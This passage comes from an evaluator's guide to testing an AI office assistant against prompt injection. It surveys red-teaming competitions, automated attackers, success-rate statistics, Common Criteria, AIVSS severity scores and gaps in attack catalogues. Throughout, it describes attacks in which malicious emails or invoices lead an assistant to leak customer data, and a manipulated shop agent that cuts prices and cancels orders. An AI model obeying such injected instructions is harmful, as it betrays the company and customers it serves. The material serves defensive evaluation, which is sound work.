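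Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) tested their own defence more thoroughly in *Render Before Reading*. It turns untrusted text into a picture before the model reads it, because models are less likely to obey instructions in pictures. With the defence in place, seven fixed attack templates had a success rate of 7.7 per cent against GPT-5.4 mini on AgentDojo. When the researchers pooled attacks found by two automated methods and by human experts, the worst-case rate was 31.0 per cent with the defence and 83.3 per cent without it. The 7.7 and 31.0 per cent figures cover different selections of tasks, so they aren't strictly comparable. The defence clearly helps, but testing it with the templates alone made it look much more effective than it is.

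New attacks still succeed much more often than old ones against newer models. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) found in *AutoPI* that AgentDojo's own attack text succeeded in 10.4 per cent of scenarios against Qwen3.6-35B, a current model with public weights. Their automated attacker, AutoPI, succeeded in more than 70 per cent. Part of the difference is that AutoPI could try hundreds of times in each scenario while the fixed text had one try, but real attackers can also try repeatedly.

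### Competitions, experts and programs

A public competition can produce far more attacks than any company's own team. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) and its successor by Dziemian and colleagues analyse contests run by the security company Gray Swan. In the first contest, from 8 March to 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, for $171,800 in prizes. AI systems judged the entries first, and experts from the British and American AI institutes could decide appeals. More than 62,000 attacks succeeded, and participants got every model to commit every kind of violation on the list.

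Indirect prompt injection succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions and direct injection in 5.7 per cent. For the company assistant, this supports ranking the stranger's email as a greater threat than the curious employee, though the scenarios differed in many other ways. The organisers turned the results into a benchmark of 4,700 attacks. Most of the 19 models they tested on it broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 tries. The benchmark was demanding when it appeared, but its attacks have become more dated since.

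The second competition had 464 participants, 13 models and a prize fund of $40,000. The share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5 per cent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in which it was tested, which matters more than the overall rate to a company worried about one particular leak.

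Attacks that beat a robust model often beat weaker ones too. The 44 attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5 had success rates between 44 and 81 per cent against the other models, but none of the attacks that succeeded against the open model Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also notes this pattern. A tester with little time should therefore start with attacks that have already beaten a robust model.

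A large crowd doesn't guarantee even coverage, because participants choose their own targets. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attack that worked across several scenarios and models with little change. Four of the families each came from a single participant, so the models might have looked safer if those four people hadn't taken part. A company also can't easily show its confidential documents and internal tools to hundreds of strangers, so it would learn about the licensed model but not about its own set-up.

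Experts can work on the company's actual system under a confidentiality agreement. In Zhang's study, seven experts spent 144 hours attacking four models, which cost about $20,000, or roughly $140 an hour. Srivastava and colleagues criticise manual red teaming as slow, expensive and inconsistent. Experts are worth the cost when an attack depends on understanding the business. A tester who learns that suppliers often change their bank details in December might send a fake notice of new details that month, when it wouldn't seem unusual.

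*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compares the instructions that organisers give to human and AI red teamers. People can use judgement to turn background information into a plan of attack, but they mostly work through simple interfaces. Agents can work through any interface but need detailed instructions on how to attack. Organisers usually score people's results afterwards, while an agent receives a score during the search and uses it to decide what to try next. If the score rewards replies that only sound harmful, the agent will produce more of them.

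Opinion on whether people or programs are the stronger attackers has changed quickly. Programs had long been better than people at fooling image classifiers, but Nasr and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that people were still more effective at attacking language models. In their competition, which had more than 500 participants, people succeeded in every scenario and a fixed attack succeeded in none.

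By July 2026 there was evidence for the opposite view. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduced an automated attacker, also called GPT-Red, which OpenAI had trained against models that were learning to resist it. On a copy of Gray Swan's second competition, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for people. After practising in a simulation, it also got a live AI agent that ran a vending machine to cut a price to 50 cents, order an item worth more than $100 to sell for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

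The 84 per cent is impressive, but the comparison favours the program. OpenAI ran the test itself, and GPT-5.1 had joined the competition late and drawn fewer human attempts than the other models. The accompanying paper, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), also cautions that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that the program doesn't consider. Still, a company would now find it hard to justify paying people by the hour to try variations on a known kind of attack.

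In early trials, an automated attacker trained against a single model tended to settle on a narrow set of strategies, so OpenAI's researchers trained it against several models. Automated attackers can also produce unrealistic attacks by changing something that a real attacker couldn't reach, such as how a search tool works rather than a single web page. Wallace and colleagues used automatic checks to reject these attacks. Evaluators should do the same, because the company will rightly dispute a result that depends on them.

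A low success rate for an automated attacker is weaker evidence of security when the target has trained on that attacker's attacks. GPT-Red succeeded less than 4 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6, which had trained on its attacks. When Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 with strong attacks and whole scenarios held out of its training, it resisted between just over half and 89 per cent of attacks, depending on the test. Those tests were deliberately hard and their scoring was imperfect, but they are probably a better guide to how the model would fare against a new attacker.

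| Method | What it finds | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | Known weaknesses, and differences between models or versions | Little more than computing time | New attacks and those adapted to a defence |
| Human experts | Attacks that depend on the company's business or cross into its network | About $140 an hour in Zhang's study | Anything the team lacks the time or background to try |
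| Automated attacker | Many working variations, quickly | From under a second of processor time per attempt to a very large training run | Techniques it has learned to neglect, and scenarios nobody set up |
| Public competition | A wide range of attacks, including some that work on many models | $40,000 and $171,800 in prizes for Gray Swan's two, plus preparation and judging | Weaknesses in a confidential set-up, and targets that few people choose |

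For the company assistant, a sensible plan would be to run a benchmark on the licensed model, then run an automated attacker against the test copy, and reserve the experts for the top threats and the route into the network. According to the review by Srivastava and colleagues, Microsoft's *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* similarly concluded that automation increases coverage but people remain indispensable.

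### What is a clean result worth?

Critics complain that red teaming has no settled meaning. The term covers seven experts working for 144 hours, a month-long contest with almost 2,000 participants and a program that took one of OpenAI's larger training runs to produce. A supplier who claims to have "red-teamed" an assistant could mean any of these, or an afternoon of testing by one employee. Reporting a success rate doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because Srivastava and colleagues note that a rate belongs to one session and may not be reproducible.

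A deeper objection is that red teaming can prove that a flaw exists but never that none does. Even if the attacks in 500 invoices fail, the next might succeed. The 12 defences that Nasr's team broke show how badly a clean result can mislead, because their near-zero attack success rates came from tests with fixed or poorly adapted attacks. Yet the same case also supports red teaming, since it took a determined effort to break the defences to show that those rates were misleading.

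Supporters of red teaming reply that no other method gives direct evidence of how a model behaves under attack, since neither inspecting its weights nor auditing it can show this. CAISI argues that competitions better show how defences will hold up against real adversaries, especially for models that already resist known attacks. The supporters' reply is convincing for the model's behaviour but not for the software around it, where checking the assistant's permissions gives better evidence than 10,000 failed attacks.

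When a red team fails to break a system, the value of that result depends on the team's skill, so an evaluator should test the team too. The simplest way is to have it attack an unprotected copy of the system. If it can't break that copy, its failure to break the protected one means very little. Zhang's study made this comparison with GPT-5.4 mini, on a test in which the user supplies the doctored document. The pooled attacks succeeded in up to 100 per cent of cases without the defence and in 17.8 per cent with it, so weak attackers can't explain the low figure.

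### Searching with a catalogue

A catalogue of attack techniques can make the claim that a system was "red-teamed" more precise. If the testers sort their results by technique and list the techniques they didn't try, another team can repeat the exercise or fill its gaps.

Damianakis and Psounis explain mathematically why the gaps matter. Let C be all the classes of technique, S the classes that the testers tried, and R(c) the share of scenarios in which the system withstands the best attack in class c. An attacker will use whichever class works best, so the system's true robustness is the lowest R(c) in C. The testers can measure only the lowest R(c) in S. Since S is part of C,

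lowest R(c) in S ≥ lowest R(c) in C

The test can therefore overstate robustness but not understate it, provided the testers find the best attack in each class they try. Suppose the assistant withstands one class of attack in 95 per cent of scenarios, another in 90 per cent and a third in 40 per cent. Testers who skip the third will report 90 per cent instead of 40, however many more attempts they make with the first two.

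An attacker free to use any technique can still overlook the best one. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60 per cent of scenarios after 150 attempts, but in only 36 per cent when the testers restricted the attacker to a single technique. The unrestricted attacker could have used that technique too, but it evidently used too many of its attempts on others.

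AutoPI avoids this by working through a catalogue of ways to word an injection. The catalogue, PIATLAS, is unrelated to MITRE's ATLAS. It has six classes, divided into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. AutoPI tries one standard attack, then writes one for each sub-technique, making at most 133 attempts per scenario. It can then rework each failed attack three times, which brings the maximum to 529. This greatly narrows the search, because the number of possible emails is practically unlimited.

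Against Qwen3.6-35B, AutoPI found a working attack for more than 90 per cent of the techniques, while none of the three rival attackers exceeded 65 per cent. At equal cost, however, a rival trained in advance succeeded in more scenarios. A company might therefore prefer that rival for testing whether anyone can get in, but it would learn more from AutoPI about what to repair.

The comparison is somewhat circular, because AutoPI uses the same catalogue to write its attacks and to measure their variety. The researchers reduced the problem by labelling every program's successful attacks with the same procedure, whichever technique the attacks were meant to use, and by adding a measure of variety that doesn't use the catalogue. AutoPI also tries one sub-technique at a time, although attacks written by people typically combine about three techniques. And it varies only the wording, so it doesn't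 test whether a calendar invitation gets past a filter that stops emails.

For the company assistant, the testers could use ATLAS to plan the steps of an attack and a more detailed catalogue, such as PIATLAS, to vary the wording of the email. Neither can include a technique that nobody has thought of yet, so the objection about undiscovered flaws still partly holds. The testers should therefore reserve some of their time, perhaps a fifth, for attacks that aren't based on any catalogue.

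## From test results to a pass or a fail

After the red-team exercise, the evaluator has a log of attempted attacks on the company assistant, most of which failed. To decide whether the assistant passes, the evaluator has to estimate how it would fare against untried attacks and decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Reporting an attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal under stated conditions. Suppose the evaluator sends the assistant 50 malicious invoices, ten times each, and customer data leaves the company in 25 of the 500 attempts. If those 25 successes came from 20 different invoices, 5 per cent of attempts succeeded, but 40 per cent of the invoices succeeded at least once.

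*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that researchers often compare success rates that measure different things. The inventors of a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation reported a success rate of 89 per cent against Llama 2, an early open model, and 31 per cent for a rival method. But they collected 392 answers to each harmful request with their own method and picked the most promising one. They collected only one answer per request with the rival method. A request that works only 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

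Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 plain requests, without any jailbreak, to a version of Llama 2, 50 times each, using a setting that makes answers more random. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one answer complied. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier comparison had reached 88 per cent, though with a different judge. Some of the requests were hardly harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, so the 83 per cent overstates how unsafe the model was. The result still shows how much an attacker can gain just by repeating a request.

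A rate therefore needs several other facts beside it.

| What to report | Example for the company assistant |
|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Customer data leaves the company |
| Number of attempts | 50 invoices, ten times each |
| Attacker's access and knowledge | Can send an email; hasn't seen the system prompt |
| Judge of success | A program that searches the log of outgoing mail for the fake customers' names |
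| System | Model version, system prompt, permissions |
| Result | 25 of 500 attempts; 20 of 50 invoices |

The judge can distort the rate. Let *a* be the true success rate, *s* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of failures that the judge mistakes for successes. On average, the evaluator will measure

*s* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems have a true rate of 50 per cent and the judge correctly classifies 80 per cent of the answers from each. The measured rates are 46 and 60 per cent because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two systems. False alarms matter even more when the true rate is low. A judge that wrongly flags 2 per cent of failures will report a rate of 2 per cent for an assistant that never leaks anything. Searching the mail log avoids most of these errors, but it would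 miss a customer list that the assistant had translated or encoded.

Evaluators also need to check why an attack failed. In *SoK*, a former evaluator's analysis of why product evaluations go wrong, Patel (2026) points out that a device has to refuse a forbidden action for the right reason. If the assistant couldn't open an invoice because the file was damaged, the failed attack is not evidence that the assistant resists hidden instructions.

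### What a clean result can rule out

Let *p* be the probability that one attempt succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

An evaluator who has seen *n* attempts fail can use the same reasoning to find out how large *p* could still be. By convention, statisticians usually reject a value of *p* if it would produce such a clean result less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value they can't reject satisfies

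(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound on *p* is about 3/*n*.

After 150 failed attacks, *p* could be as high as 3/150, or 2 per cent. An attacker who makes 100 attempts at that rate succeeds at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent. The true value of *p* may be far lower, even zero, but 150 failures don't rule out the possibility that the assistant would probably give up the customer list to an attacker who sends 100 emails.

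The evaluator would need about 5,800 failures in a row to bring the 87 per cent down to 5 per cent. An imperfect judge raises the number of failures needed, because some apparent failures may be successes that the judge missed. If the judge recognises only 70 per cent of successes, the upper bound on the success rate after *n* apparent failures becomes about 3/(0.7 × *n*), or 2.9 per cent after 150.

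### Similar emails and attackers who learn

These formulas assume that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. Attacks on a language model rarely meet either condition.

Suppose that the 150 emails consist of 15 basic texts, each in ten slightly different versions, and that all versions of a text succeed or fail together. The evaluator has then made only 15 independent attempts. Solving the equation with *n* = 15 shows that up to 18 per cent of such texts could still work.

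An average can also hide large differences between attacks. If every invoice works 2 per cent of the time, an attacker who sends one of them 100 times has the 87 per cent chance calculated above. If one invoice in 50 always works and the others never do, the average is still 2 per cent, but an attacker who picks one at random and sends it 100 times has only a 2 per cent chance. Sending 100 different invoices would work better. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect in an experiment with 100 harmful requests. As they made the model's answers more random, the average success rate of a single try stayed near 20 per cent over most of the range, but the share of requests that worked at least once in 49 tries rose. This happened because more requests had gone from practically no chance of working to a small chance, which made a success likelier over repeated tries.

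Attackers who learn from their failures are a more serious problem. The bound applies to emails like the ones the evaluator sent, and an attacker who studies the assistant's replies will soon send different ones. Repeating a benchmark's old attacks, however many times, would not have shown how well CAISI's new ones worked. The evaluator can count an adaptive attacker's entire search as one attempt and run several searches from scratch. If none of 20 searches succeeds, a similar attacker's chance of success could still be about 14 per cent.

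The company can also improve its odds by limiting *k*. If the mail system blocks a sender after five suspicious emails, the attacker needs 20 addresses to make 100 attempts, and somebody may notice the attack.

### The Common Criteria

Evaluators of conventional products faced the problem of an unlimited attacker long ago. Their main answer is the Common Criteria, an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) for evaluating the security of products such as routers and smart cards. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 18045, sets out the evaluators' work step by step. Its current text, the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), is 471 pages long. An accredited laboratory carries out the evaluation, a national body reviews it, and more than 30 countries recognise the certificates.

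The vendor first writes a security target, which lists the parts of the product the laboratory will examine and the security claims the vendor makes for them. A protection profile does the same for a whole category of products, such as network devices, so that buyers can compare them. The laboratory then sets up the product according to the vendor's instructions, tests the claims and searches for vulnerabilities.

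The certificate covers one version of the product in one configuration, and only the parts inside the boundary that the vendor drew. Patel warns that vendors can leave security functions to the product's surroundings and assume they work, without anyone testing them. A supplier of the assistant's software could treat the language model as part of the surroundings and assume that it ignores instructions in emails. The certificate would be valid, but it would not cover the most important weakness, which is that the model may follow those instructions.

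Buyers may also expect too much of the search for vulnerabilities. When an evaluation follows a protection profile, the laboratory usually searches public sources for known weaknesses and tests whether an attacker with "basic attack potential" could exploit them. This attacker has limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) confirms that evaluators don't have to test weaknesses that only a stronger attacker could exploit. The note also calls for a new search of vulnerability databases if the last one was 30 days or more before the final report, but new weaknesses in a language model could emerge sooner than that.

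Even a more demanding evaluation can miss a serious flaw. Researchers found ROCA, a weakness in encryption keys, in chips certified as resistant to highly capable attackers. Another certified product, a device for entering PINs, could be defeated using a small hole in its case and a paperclip. These cases show that a certificate doesn't prove that a product has no flaws. They aren't evidence that certificates are worthless, since Patel worked at a single American laboratory and makes no claim about how common such failures are.

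### Attack potential, applied to one email

Attack potential is a score for the effort an attack needs. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, calculates it from elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the target, access to samples, equipment and the window of opportunity. The evaluator adds up the points for these factors, and a higher total means a more difficult attack. A product passes if no attack up to the required level succeeds.

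The table shows scores for three ways to use a malicious email to steal the customer list. The points are invented and run from 0 (no obstacle) to 4. The official methodology has its own tables. "Access" combines samples with the window of opportunity.

| Factor | An expert writes a new email by hand | A criminal runs an automated attacker | A criminal copies a published email |
|---|---|---|---|
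| Time | 3 (three weeks) | 1 (one night) | 0 (minutes) |
| Expertise | 3 (has attacked many models) | 1 (can install a program) | 0 (none) |
| Knowledge | 1 (guesses that an assistant reads the mail) | 1 (the same guess) | 1 (the same guess) |
| Access | 1 (rents a similar model for practice) | 1 (rents a similar model for practice) | 0 (needs only an address) |
| Equipment | 0 (a laptop) | 1 (rented computing time) | 0 (a laptop) |
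| Total | 8 | 5 | 1 |

Suppose the assistant has to withstand every attack that scores 6 or less. It passes while only experts can write an email that works. It fails once someone publishes a program that can find such an email overnight, even though neither the assistant nor the email has changed.

Common Criteria evaluators have always had to deal with attacks that become easier. But an attack on a chip may still require a laboratory after somebody has published the method, while an email attack can lose nearly all its points at once. The result also depends on whether the evaluator scores the work of finding the email or of sending it again. Older versions of the Common Criteria distinguished between identifying and exploiting a weakness, but the general standard dropped the distinction with version 3.1, according to JIL's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security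 Boxes*. An evaluator of the assistant should restore the distinction and report both scores. Evaluators can use automated attackers too, and an evaluation that includes the best available one will stay valid longer.

Little has been published on applying the scheme itself to AI. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) judges attacks on AI systems by their goal, the knowledge they require and their cost, which resembles attack potential, but it doesn't describe a Common Criteria evaluation. It also considers whether a completely different attack would reach the same goal for less money, because a reasonable attacker would probably choose that one. For example, a competitor who can bribe a salesperson for the customer list doesn't need to spend three weeks trying to get it from a language model.

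Patel mentions early work by Lopez-Flores and Muñoz on keeping certificates for learning systems up to date, but regards the requirements as an open problem. A conventional requirement is a list an evaluator can check, such as the encryption methods a router supports. A learned model has no such list of behaviours, its version changes whenever its weights do, and people discover its typical failures instead of specifying them in advance. The supplier could still certify the software that limits the assistant's database rights, because those rights can be listed.

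### Severity scores for flaws in AI systems

Attack potential measures how hard an attack is. Security teams also need to know how serious a flaw is, so they can fix the worst ones first. For conventional software, they generally use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a flaw a score from 0 to 10. The base score takes into account how an attacker reaches the system, which rights the attacker needs, whether a user has to do something, and how badly the attack harms the system and others connected to it. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and scores of 9.0 or more are Critical.

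The harm a flaw in a language model can do depends heavily on where the model runs. OWASP has therefore developed AIVSS, a scoring system for AI agents that starts from the CVSS score and adjusts it to the deployment. The project released version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

The assessor gives 0, 0.5 or 1 point for each of ten features, such as acting without approval, powerful tools and memory that lasts between sessions. With *B* for the CVSS base score and *F* for the sum of these points, the formula is

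score = (*B* + (10 − *B*) × *F*/10 × *T*) × *M*

*T* is 1 if criminals already use the attack, 0.97 if somebody has demonstrated it and 0.5 if it is only theoretical. *M* is 1 without effective safeguards, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of an online assistant through prompt injection. The flaw has a base score of only 2.1, but the assistant's features add up to 6.5 points, so the final score is 2.1 + 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or 7.1. OWASP sensibly concludes that in such a case the company should focus on restricting the agent rather than on the flaw.

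For the company assistant, we assume that the malicious email has a base score of 7.0 and that somebody has demonstrated the attack. On a plausible reading of the rules, the assistant currently gets 6 points for its features. It would get 4.5 if employees had to approve every action and the company limited the assistant's database rights.

| Safeguards | Assistant at present | With approval and limited rights |
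|---|---|---|
| None or weak (*M* = 1) | 8.7, High | 8.3, High |
| Partial (*M* = 0.83) | 7.3, High | 6.9, Medium |
| Strong (*M* = 0.67) | 5.9, Medium | 5.6, Medium |

Approval and limited rights would make the theft much harder, but counted only as features, they lower the score by just 0.4. The assessor's opinion of the safeguards has a far larger effect, and it isn't clear whether approval should count as a safeguard as well as a feature. Strong safeguards also limit any score to 6.7, so even the most dangerous flaw becomes Medium. But no safeguard can lower the score by more than a third, even one that makes the attack impossible. OWASP calls this limit provisional and intends to adjust it when companies report their experience.

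The scores may not separate flaws well either. OWASP's ten worked examples, which assume no effective safeguards, have base scores from 2.1 to 9.4, and three are rated Critical. After the adjustment, seven are Critical and three are High. OWASP warns against averaging scores or reading anything into small differences within a band, because the scores only rank flaws. That also casts some doubt on the formula, which adds and multiplies such numbers.

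*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) argues that any fixed score makes a changing AI system look more stable than it is. Its own system draws on more than 1,200 reported incidents and simulates how a score could vary. A range conveys uncertainty better than a single number, but someone still has to choose the simulation's inputs.

One score can therefore help a company decide which flaw in a particular deployment to repair first. It shouldn't be used to decide whether the assistant passes, and a score that the model's developer calculated for a different deployment is of little use. The evaluator should publish the inputs along with the score so that a customer with different permissions can recalculate it.

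### Three kinds of pass mark

An evaluator can set a threshold as an absolute rate, a comparison with a baseline, or a minimum effort for the attacker. The draft prEN 18282 has a subclause on acceptance criteria but probably leaves providers to set most of the numbers.

An absolute rate is easy to understand, and the company can derive it from the harm it will accept. If it expects 1,000 malicious emails a year and will tolerate one leak in ten years, *p* must not exceed 1 in 10,000. To show this by the 3/*n* rule, the evaluator would need 30,000 independent attempts without a success. Few evaluators could write that many truly different emails, so the company may have to rely on limits in the software to meet such a target.

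A pass mark of zero successful attacks means little without a stated number of attempts. An assistant that leaks on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 61 per cent chance of passing a test with 500 attempts, but less than a 1 per cent chance with 5,000. A company that can choose its evaluator would therefore have good reason to prefer one that makes fewer attempts.

Comparing a system with a baseline works well for updates. The evaluator runs the same attacks on the old and new versions and fails the new one if it does worse, without having to decide what attack success rate is acceptable in general. The number of tries and the judge's error rates must also be the same for both, and the difference must be larger than chance would explain. If 20 of 500 attempts succeed against the old version and 30 of 500 against the new one, the new version looks 50 per cent worse. But if the attempts are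 independent, two equally strong versions would differ by at least that much about one time in seven. A more basic weakness is that an assistant can be no worse than its predecessor and still leak the customer list every week. Comparing the assistant with an unprotected copy has a similar weakness, because a filter can stop half the attacks and still let far too many through.

A threshold based on effort fits the way attackers choose targets, because a thief has little reason to spend $20,000 to steal a customer list worth $5,000. The evaluator could require the assistant to withstand 100 hours of work by experts who know the system prompt, as well as a named automated attacker with 500 attempts per scenario. This avoids the impossible requirement that no attack ever succeed. But an attacker who can sell the same method for use against 1,000 companies can afford to spend far more than one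 customer list is worth. The result can also go out of date as soon as a better attacker appears, so the verdict needs a date and a list of the tools used.

For the company assistant, the evaluator could combine the three, using the required effort to set who attacks and for how long, an absolute rate to judge whether the customer list is safe enough, and a comparison to judge whether an update needs a complete new evaluation. The rate could be more lenient for harmless failures, such as an unwanted calendar entry. The company and the evaluator should agree on all of this before the first attempt, since either side could find reasons for a different pass mark once it knows the result.

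### Certified robustness

All of these verdicts depend on which attacks the testers tried. Certified robustness instead proves that no attack within a stated limit can change a model's output. The toy classifier of stop signs, for example, gives each of 10,000 pixels a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker may change each pixel by at most *e*, the total can change by at most 10,000 × 0.01 × *e*, or 100*e*. A picture with a total of 1.5 therefore stays above zero and keeps its label under any such attack with *e* below 0.015, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

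Real classifiers are too complicated for such a short calculation. A program can work out the lowest and highest values that each part of the network could take, but these ranges tend to widen from layer to layer. The program may therefore fail to certify a picture even when no attacker could change its classification.

Another method, randomised smoothing, works with larger models. The evaluator adds random noise to many copies of the picture, has the model label each one, and takes the most common label as the answer. Let *q* be the probability that a noisy copy gets this label, and *σ* the standard deviation of the noise. If *q* is above one half, the answer can't change as long as the attacker's change is smaller than

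*σ* × Φ⁻¹(*q*)

Here the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With *σ* = 0.25 and *q* = 0.99, the limit is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. A change of that size, spread evenly over 10,000 pixels, alters each pixel by about 0.006.

The evaluator must estimate *q* from a sample, so the 3/*n* rule applies again. If 300 noisy copies all get the same label, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that at most about 1 per cent of all such copies would get a different one. The copies are independent this time, because the evaluator draws the noise at random and no attacker can influence it.

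The proof covers one picture and one kind of change. An attacker who puts a large sticker on the stop sign doesn't have to stay within the limit of 0.006 per pixel. Adding more noise raises the limit but makes it harder for the model to recognise the picture.

For text, an evaluator might certify that a spam filter's verdict stays the same if an attacker replaces up to three words with synonyms from a fixed list. But no such limit applies when an attacker writes an entirely new email to the company assistant.

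## Where standards and known attacks fail to meet

A company can follow a standard, pass tests drawn from an attack catalogue and still have its customer list stolen. The catalogue may omit the attack, or the standard may not require a defence against it. Sometimes a standard requires a defence that nobody knows how to build. Other attacks span subjects covered in separate documents, or appear after both the standard and the catalogue were published. These gaps have different remedies, so an evaluator who finds one should report which kind it is.

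### Attacks missing from a catalogue

In 2025 Kiribuchi and colleagues matched the attacks in their guide with those in ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy. Five attacks were missing from ATLAS and two from NIST's taxonomy, including one missing from both. The table shows all six with invented examples.

| Attack | Against the company assistant | Match in ATLAS | Match in NIST's taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
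| Attribute inference | Works out a fact about one customer, such as an illness, from the model's answers and what the attacker already knows | None | Reconstruction |
| Property inference | Works out what share of the fine-tuning mails were complaints | None | Property inference |
| Prompt stealing | Works back from an answer to the prompt that produced it | None | Data extraction |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Trains the model further until it ignores its safeguards | None | None |
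| Rowhammer | Corrupts the memory of the server that runs the model | None | Model extraction |
| Code injection | Hides a program in a model file that the company loads | Two entries, including unsafe model files | None |

The gaps differ in size. ATLAS had a general entry on extracting information from a model by querying it. Kiribuchi and colleagues match this entry to the whole group of attacks on training data. An evaluator who started from ATLAS would have found the entry, with membership inference listed under it, but nothing to suggest testing for property inference.

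That omission matters because a defence against one of these attacks may do nothing against the other. Mauri and Damiani define training data as confidential if replacing any single record makes no difference to what an observer can learn about that record. Suppose 1,000 of the company's 5,000 fine-tuning mails are complaints. Replacing one mail changes the share of complaints by at most 0.02 percentage points, so a model could satisfy the definition and still reveal to a competitor that a fifth of the company's mail is complaints.

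The match between a standard and an attack can also be too narrow. NIST's entry on model extraction covers model theft, but an attacker who corrupts the server's memory may want to damage the model instead.

These results describe the catalogues of 2025. The number of techniques in ATLAS grew by about half between September 2025 and May 2026, so an evaluator should look up each of the five in the current release before calling it missing. Searching by name may not be enough, because MITRE renames entries (AI Attack Staging used to be ML Attack Staging) and can describe an attack under a broader heading.

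NIST's taxonomy also lists some attacks more than once. Kiribuchi and colleagues point out that it gives model poisoning three numbers, and that its entries on indirect prompt injection and "misaligned outputs" describe identical attacks with different goals. A supplier who tested one attack could therefore claim to have covered two entries.

Comparing catalogues can also reveal gaps. *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks* (Ogbanufe and Agrawal, 2026) checked 52 ATLAS case studies against OWASP's ten risks for language models and found substantial but uneven agreement, with three kinds of gap. Some OWASP risks rarely appear in the case studies, some weaknesses are specific to one kind of data, such as images, and OWASP's list leaves out what attackers do to prepare.

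Not all of these gaps need closing. OWASP writes for developers, who can't stop a criminal from practising on a rented model at home. A risk that rarely appears in the case studies may be rare in practice, or victims may not notice or report it. Misinformation, ninth on OWASP's list, can occur without an attacker, so there is little reason to include it in a catalogue of attacks.

### Can anyone count the gaps in a standard?

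For *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025), five researchers read three documents line by line: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a toolkit on AI and data protection from the UK's data protection regulator (the Information Commissioner's Office, or ICO), and the EU's checklist for trustworthy AI (ALTAI). They noted every passage that could weaken security if a company followed it as written, and rated each of these "concerns" for probability, from 1 to 5, and severity, from 1 to 4.

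Four experts from industry then reviewed a selection of the concerns, mostly the more serious ones. A concern was kept if at least three of them had seen it in practice or thought it plausible. The study lists 136 concerns in all and reports that NIST's framework leaves 69 per cent of the identified risks unaddressed, ALTAI 75 per cent and the ICO's toolkit 80 per cent.

Those percentages don't measure what they appear to measure. The formula is

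gap = concerns with a high or extremely high rating ÷ all concerns

A concern counts as "unaddressed" if the researchers gave it a high rating. The formula does not count how many attacks a document deals with successfully. A standard with one concern, rated high, would have a gap of 100 per cent, while one with 100 concerns, 40 of them rated high, would have a gap of only 40 per cent.

The published percentages also don't match the researchers' counts. One of their tables swaps the NIST and ALTAI rows, so the figures below are based on their text.

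| Document | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Gap by the formula | Published gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's framework | 78 | 49 | 63% | 69% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 61% | 75% |
| ICO's toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63% | 80% |

The documents hardly differ under Madhavan and colleagues' own formula. The abstract of their revised paper, released in July 2025, still gives the higher percentages.

Two of the researchers' other scores depend on how many root causes they identified in each document. They sorted the concerns by root cause, such as an ambiguous specification, worked out each cause's share of the total risk, and averaged the shares. Because the shares always add up to 1, the average is 0.25 for any document with four causes and 0.33 for any document with three. ALTAI's 0.33 looks worse than the 0.25 of the other two only because its concerns were sorted into three causes instead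 of four.

The "Attack Vector Potential Index" is supposed to show how exposed a document leaves its users. It multiplies each cause's share of the concerns by its share of the risk, then adds up the results. A document scores high if most of its concerns have the same cause, whatever that cause is. For ALTAI, 19 of the 28 concerns have one cause, five another and four a third. Squaring and adding these shares gives

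(19/28)² + (5/28)² + (4/28)² = 0.51

This matches the published score, and the same calculation gives the 0.29 for NIST and the 0.30 for the ICO. ALTAI therefore ranked as the most exposed because its concerns resemble one another.

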